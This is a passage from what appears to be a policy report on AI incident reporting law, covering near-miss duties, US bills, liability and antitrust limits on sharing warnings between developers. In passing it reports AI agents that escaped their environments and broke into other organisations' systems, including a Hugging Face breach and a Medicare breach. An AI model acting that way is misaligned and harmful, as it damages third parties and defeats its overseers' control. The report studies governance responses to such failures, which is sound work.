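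California's threshold depends mostly on how much harm an event did, and the EU's depends partly on whether the model was on sale. Neither law is designed around what other developers could learn. The late-May escape at OpenAI was the most useful warning of the year, but it apparently met neither threshold.

### GovAI's proposals

In September, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published its recommendations, two of which would close the gaps just described. One would require developers to report near misses, and the other would extend the reporting duty to models in training, testing and internal use. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report what it saw in May and June.

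Such a duty needs a careful definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm, and says that there was still no agreed definition in July 2025. OpenAI's search covered billions of agent runs. If things went wrong as often as in Anthropic's security tests, a billion runs would produce about 43,000 events. The true rate is probably much lower, because most runs do not involve a request to break into something, but even a tenth as many events would overwhelm a small office. A regulator could ask for one report on each kind of failure instead of one for every affected run.

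GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The reviews of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI says they left important questions unanswered. METR and Redwood agreed the terms of their work with the company they were assessing. An investigator with legal powers would not need such an agreement, much as a federal board can investigate an air crash without the airline's permission. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to do this, with both compulsory and voluntary reporting.

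Other recommendations would require developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent had done something. Hugging Face spent days under attack and several more without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents. Penalties and reciprocity both depend on knowing whom to hold responsible, so better attribution would strengthen almost any substitute for trust.

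GovAI also proposes that governments test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Governments would also require developers to plan repairs, show that they have made them and share the lessons across the industry. The current EU regime does not require developers to share those lessons routinely.

### Bills in Congress

As of autumn 2026, US federal law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents, though several bills would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), its main requirements are that the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

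A penalty of $1 million a day could have reached $29 million if it had applied to the 29 days between OpenAI's recording of the Medicare breach and its email. But if a regulator caught only one such delay in a hundred, a company would expect to pay about $10,000 for each day of silence, a fiftieth of what OpenAI was spending daily to search its records. A penalty this size would deter silence much better if someone outside the company could inspect those records.

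Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the incident-reporting requirements and provides for independent organisations to review developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach the House floor in December. The original draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. If Congress adopted that override but weakened the reporting requirements, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

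Anthropic sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and give registered outside evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The evaluators' duty is more novel because it does not depend on the developer's willingness to disclose. It might still not have covered this year's break-ins. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage on the billion-dollar scale that the draft uses for its strongest powers.

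MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the House's annual defence bill would create a narrower scheme, a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. This could give the department a useful record of failures in the systems it develops or buys, but it would not require developers to report accidents in their own laboratories.

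### Whether a duty to report discourages sharing

The Frontier Model Forum warns that compulsory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing. Suppose an engineer wants to tell five rival companies about a near miss that may or may not meet the legal definition of an incident. Her company's lawyer could object that the message would be written proof that the company knew about the event and thought it important. If she doesn't send it, a regulator is less likely to ask why the company did not report the event.

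The two-firm disclosure game gives some idea of how much the risk of an official inquiry raises the trust a firm needs before it shares a report. If a firm loses 4 units by sending a report, it needs to believe there is only a 7 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate. If the report also has a one-in-ten chance of setting off an inquiry that would lose the firm 40 units, the expected loss doubles to 8 and the required chance rises to 44 per cent.

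But the calculation holds only if sharing is what leads to the inquiry. If the firm must report the event anyway, and expects the regulator to find out if it does not, it faces the same inquiry whether or not it also tells its rivals. Sharing may even become less risky, since the firm has less left to keep secret. The Forum's warning therefore applies mainly when sharing itself triggers the duty to report, or when the definition is so vague that sharing looks like a confession.

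A duty to disclose incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. If a company's obligations begin when it discovers an incident, its safest legal course may be not to search old records. Anthropic's review would then have been a legal risk that a less careful company could avoid. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to keep records and search them regularly, so that ignorance is no longer a defence.

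The incidents of 2026 give little support to the warning that legal duties discourage voluntary sharing. The duties in force hardly applied to the early failures, so developers had plenty of room to share near misses voluntarily, but no public evidence shows that they did. They may have warned one another privately, and fear of future laws may have discouraged some sharing.

Compulsory and voluntary reporting already exist together in older industries. Nuclear plants must report certain defects to the NRC and still tell INPO much more, while American aviation combines compulsory accident reports with NASA's voluntary system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one design. The Forum's point is best taken as advice about drafting a law,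 which could say, for instance, that joining a sharing scheme creates no new duty and that a regulator may not treat a message sent through it as an admission.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Disclosure had legal consequences for OpenAI within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August and that fifteen states had told it to preserve its documents. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian government taskforce was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken criminal law.

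Google kept its own break-ins from the public for seven weeks and faced no public questions about them in that time, though it had informed federal authorities and the affected companies. A lawyer comparing Google with OpenAI could reasonably conclude that publicity brings trouble that silence would postpone. OpenAI is an imperfect example, because Hugging Face had already exposed the attack, but the comparison shows how the law can burden companies that disclose incidents without also burdening those that stay silent.

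A safe harbour would change this if it resembled the FAA's immunity for pilots who report. A regulator can waive its own fines but usually can't stop a customer or a victim from suing. Congress could limit such lawsuits, as it did for cyber threat information in 2015, but this might be unfair to victims. Hugging Face had to repair its systems after an attack it did nothing to provoke, and a law that took away its right to compensation would leave it to bear the repair costs so that other companies would report more openly. Lawmakers could instead waive punishment for prompt reports and preserve victims' right to compensation.

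Victims do not always want to sue. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent, and the two companies investigated the breach together. He has also asked for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did. He seems to want to learn what happened, which a settlement with a confidentiality clause could prevent.

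### Antitrust law

Competition law is the obstacle that AI executives mention most. In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. Three days later, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

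The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Amodei was discussing how companies might jointly slow the development of their most capable models, while Lehane was talking about safety work already under way. Asianet Newsable, summarising Bloomberg's report, says the companies' talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down.

American officials were suspicious of any exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps new competitors out. If the largest developers could write safety rules together and persuade the government to impose them on everyone, smaller rivals might struggle to comply. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies had similar doubts.

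The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, was more receptive. Stanley Woodward, who headed its antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet with any developer that had a specific concern. Mondaq adds that the department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can already ask the department to state, in a business-review letter, whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

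Woodward pointed to a statement his department and the FTC issued in 2014. It said companies could share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, without much antitrust risk, as long as they avoided subjects like prices, output and business plans. A similar statement on AI could cover jailbreaks, escaped agents and faulty test environments.

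Official guidance describes what the two federal agencies intend to do, but a state or a private company could still sue, and a court could disagree with the agencies. The 2015 law on cyber threats gives companies firmer protection, but few contributed to the government's cybersecurity exchange.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

Sharing threat data is different from agreeing to slow development, but people often confuse the two when they argue about antitrust. Suppose Anthropic tells five rivals that its test environment had an unexpected connection to the internet and that they should check theirs. Each company then decides for itself what to do. Customers lose nothing, and the companies still compete just as hard.

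Suppose the six agree not to train a more powerful model until next summer. Even if they do this for safety, they are limiting their output, and American courts are very suspicious of such agreements among competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a "naked" output restriction, one whose only purpose is to reduce competition, is illegal in itself, so a court need not weigh its benefits. If the agreement is part of a legitimate joint project, the companies can present its benefits in court. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has judged to be naked.

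Some cases fall between the two. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first suspicious records. Asking its rivals to stop theirs until Irregular had fixed the problem would have had an obvious safety purpose, but it could also have delayed their next models. The safest course would be to send the facts, recommend a check and let each company decide whether to pause. A joint safety institution could follow that rule for most incidents, and go to the government when it thought everyone needed to stop.

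Amodei's proposals also differ in how much legal help they need. A company can admit independent evaluators without anyone else's agreement. Common limits on computing power or training runs would require an agreement between competitors, so his request for government support seems well founded there. A 1984 law on joint research gives companies only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

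Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The published descriptions do not suggest that it would protect an agreement to slow development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already been added.

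The full House had passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, before these reports. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. The full Senate still had to pass a bill, and the two chambers would then have to agree on a common text. By early December there was no public report that the exemption had become law. If it does, a developer that finds an escaped agent will have one less reason to keep the discovery from its rivals, but it still won't have to tell them.
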